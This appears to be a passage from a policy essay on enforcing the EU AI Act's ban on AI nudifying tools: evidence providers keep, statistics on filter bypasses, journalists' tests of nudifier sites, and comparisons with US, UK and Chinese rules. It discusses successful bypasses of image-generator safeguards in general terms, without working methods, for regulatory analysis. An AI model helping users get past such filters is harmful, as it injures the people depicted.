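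These requests show how the two laws can work together, though they are not findings that anyone broke the law. A nudifying app run from outside the EU may ignore a fine for years, but it loses customers once an app store removes it. The requests don't reach everyone who keeps such services running, and Shultz and colleagues want payment providers, website hosts and domain registrars to have their own duties too.

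For an AI system built into a very large platform, recital 32 makes the platform's risk assessments, corrective measures and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards. In X's case, the starting point would be poor, because none of the three risk reports Vergnolle studied named Grok as a risk.

Under the same recital, authorities can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the Commission learns from its current investigation of X how long Grok's corrections took, it might therefore have to request the same documents again for a case under the AI Act. This protects companies from having information they provided for one purpose used as evidence for another, but it will also waste some time. Authorities must take each other's fines for the same conduct into account, so that the total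 stays proportionate.

### What a provider would want on file

No rule lists the evidence a provider needs to defend its follow-up. The evidence in the table is inferred from the elements of the ban and the factors for setting fines.

| What an authority is likely to ask | Useful evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Could you have foreseen this misuse? | A dated list of the bypasses the company considered, including those reported in competitors' products |
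| Were your safeguards adequate at the time? | Test plans, counts, judging criteria and refusal rates, with a note on what comparable providers were doing |
| What did people report? | Every report, including rejected ones, with the times of arrival and reply |
| What did you do about it? | The containment, repair and retest for each confirmed case, and the reason for any delay |
| Why didn't you do more? | The measures the company rejected, with their expected effect and cost to legitimate users |
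| Did the correction reach everyone? | Release dates for each app, website and interface, and notices to business customers and hosts |
| Did you help the people affected? | Pictures removed, advice given and contacts with hotlines or police |

Companies are most likely to neglect the note on comparable providers. An authority reviewing a case in 2029 may compare a 2027 filter with much better filters from 2029. A page written in 2027 about the filters available at the time would make that mistake easy to correct.

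Records made at the time, even rough ones, are more convincing than a tidy account that lawyers prepared later. For example, the note "14:05, turned off marking tool, hotline report, checking with Anna" is good evidence that somebody turned off the tool at 14:05.

The file should hold as few pictures as possible, for the same reasons that test records should. But the AI Office can order a company to keep all the data the Office considers necessary for an investigation. A provider that can't stop automatic deletion for selected records will have trouble obeying both such an order and data protection law.

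### Does one successful bypass prove an infringement?

A single picture probably doesn't show that a provider broke the ban, because the ban doesn't require perfect safeguards. But the picture can mean very different things depending on how the authority came across it.

If an inspector chooses one request in advance, sends it once and gets a nude image, requests of that kind probably succeed more than 5% of the time, because a lower rate would produce this result in fewer than one test in 20. A complaint is weaker evidence about the rate. If users send a million hostile requests in a month and the filter stops 99.999% of them, ten will still produce an image that someone could complain about.

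An authority can often tell these situations apart by repeating the method with images of consenting or computer-generated adults. If the method fails in all 30 more tries, its success rate is probably below 10%. That makes it more likely that the original picture was an accident than the result of a reliable method, but it doesn't clear the provider, since a determined user may try hundreds of times. For CSAM, the authority may have to rely on the provider's records or police evidence, because even an inspector needs a legal basis for generating it.

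How the user obtained the picture also matters. Success with a plain request suggests that the preventive safeguards were inadequate, while success that took a long and entirely new dialogue is much weaker evidence of that.

Once a bypass has been reported, whether it still works is evidence of how well the provider corrects problems. When the company in the invented reports first received the researcher's one-sentence instruction, it could still argue that it had tested sensibly and missed something. It can't rely on that argument if the instruction works just as well two months later. An authority should therefore ask when each successful attempt was made, as well as how many there were.

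### Does a full log incriminate a careful provider?

A detailed log of reports proves that the company knew about its failures. Each confirmed bypass in the log becomes "known" misuse, which the safeguards should take into account under recital 12. The log also shows an investigator exactly how many days each case stayed open. For these reasons, a cautious lawyer might well advise the company to record less.

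The provider probably couldn't keep the log secret, either. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand a company's existing documents, even damaging ones, but could not force it to admit an infringement. If the court applies the same principle to the AI Office, the provider would have to hand over its log. The AI Office can use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act, but a judge in a victim's lawsuit might still be able to order the provider to produce its own copy.

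Keeping fewer records is still a bad idea for a careful provider, because it has to show that it corrects reported misuse and can hardly do that without a record of what people reported. Victims, researchers and journalists keep copies of the reports they send, so an empty log would look worse than a full one if those copies came out. The closest real example is the Grok case, in which the Canadian regulator did not give X and xAI the benefit of the doubt when they lacked evidence that their new safeguards worked.

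A log is incriminating if the company recorded bypasses and then did nothing about them. An entry showing that staff knew a bypass worked every time and put off the fix until after a holiday sale is close to proof of intent. This is fair, and a provider can avoid it by fixing the bypass.

A careful provider still has reason to worry that an authority might simply count reports. One company might receive 400 reports in a year because it has a good form and answers people, while another receives six because its form is hard to find. The first company would then look about 67 times worse. Judging providers this way would encourage companies across the industry to hide their forms. The authority could instead send the same test requests to both products and compare how long each company took to handle the cases it knew about.

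### What outsiders can and cannot verify

The media outlet Indicator found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifying websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU's ban took effect (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). They had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total.

The journalists uploaded a photorealistic, AI-generated image of a person to ten sites. No site rejected it for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude for free. The sites' main protection seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. According to Köver, such a service may require only an email address from new users before giving them their first few pictures for free.

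Using a generated person was ethically right, but it limits what the test can prove, because the six nudes showed nobody identifiable and were not prohibited. A site could claim that it would have blocked a photograph of a real woman who hadn't consented. That is hard to believe, but an outsider could disprove it only by uploading such a photograph. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need to be able to see fully how these sites process pictures, or need a safe harbour for tests with real photographs that people donate for the purpose.

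An authority may not need such a test for sites like these, because it could probably act on the sites' own pages. They advertise that they remove clothes, and a box ticked by whoever uploads the photograph is not reliable evidence that the person depicted consented.

General tools are much harder to check from outside, and their providers' follow-up is harder still. An outsider who sees a bypass work on Monday and fail on Friday can't tell whether the provider fixed it, the provider blocked the tester's account, or the second attempt failed by chance. Outsiders also can't see how many other people reported the same bypass. Researchers could learn more by reporting a bypass through the ordinary form and repeating it on fresh accounts at fixed intervals, using photographs of a person who has consented. Even then, only an authority with access to the case records could tell whether the provider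 treats a victim's email as seriously as a researcher's.

The Indicator investigation also shows why correction must extend beyond the site that the user sees to the companies behind it. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. The sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites. Alibaba can't retrieve the weights, but companies that supply a live service can withdraw it.

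### Deadlines and duties under other laws

The US Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The UK now has a 48-hour limit too. Shultz and colleagues point out that EU data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act amendments set no fixed deadline for removal.

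A fixed deadline is easy for victims to understand and for an authority to check. But the US duty covers only published images, so a company that runs both a social network and an image generator could delete every reported nude within the 48-hour deadline while its generator kept making new ones. The EU ban covers the generator but gives victims no deadline for action.

Copying the 48-hour limit into the ban would give companies enough time to contain a bypass but not to repair the safeguard. In the earlier worked example, the company contained a bypass in five hours and took 80 hours to finish a tested correction. A 48-hour limit on the final repair would have pushed it to release an untested filter or leave the crude restriction in place permanently.

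Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes, which xAI is challenging in court, is closer to the EU's approach because it is meant to prevent the pictures from being made as well as to remove them. The case may show how far a US state can go in regulating the tool itself. If xAI wins, American victims will rely more on having pictures removed after the harm is done.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, set more detailed rules for follow-up than the EU ban does. When providers discover illegal content, they must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. They must also give the public an easy way to complain, and must publish how they handle complaints and how long they take to respond. An early draft gave providers three months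 to retrain a model to prevent it from producing the same content again, but the final version dropped the time limit.

China's requirement that providers publish their response times would be worth borrowing, since it takes little effort and lets anyone see when a company misses its own target. The Chinese rules as a whole are a poor model, because the value of a duty to correct outputs depends on which outputs it covers, and the "illegal content" that providers must correct includes political speech.

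Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office. Serious incidents include serious harm to someone's health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A wave of fake nudes like the one on X could plausibly qualify, though no authority has ruled on this. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models have promised to submit a first report on this kind of harm within 15 days. California also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, but its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so fake nudes fall outside it.

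In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission's detailed rules for handling cases about AI systems are still in draft. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, commented on them in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

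Smaller companies that build on these models have their own complaint route, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. The channel covers the model provider's duties, including the duty to give downstream companies certain information. If the photo-editing company's supplier refused to provide this information about its model, the company could complain there. In the meantime, it would still have to protect its own users by adding filters or turning off the affected tool.
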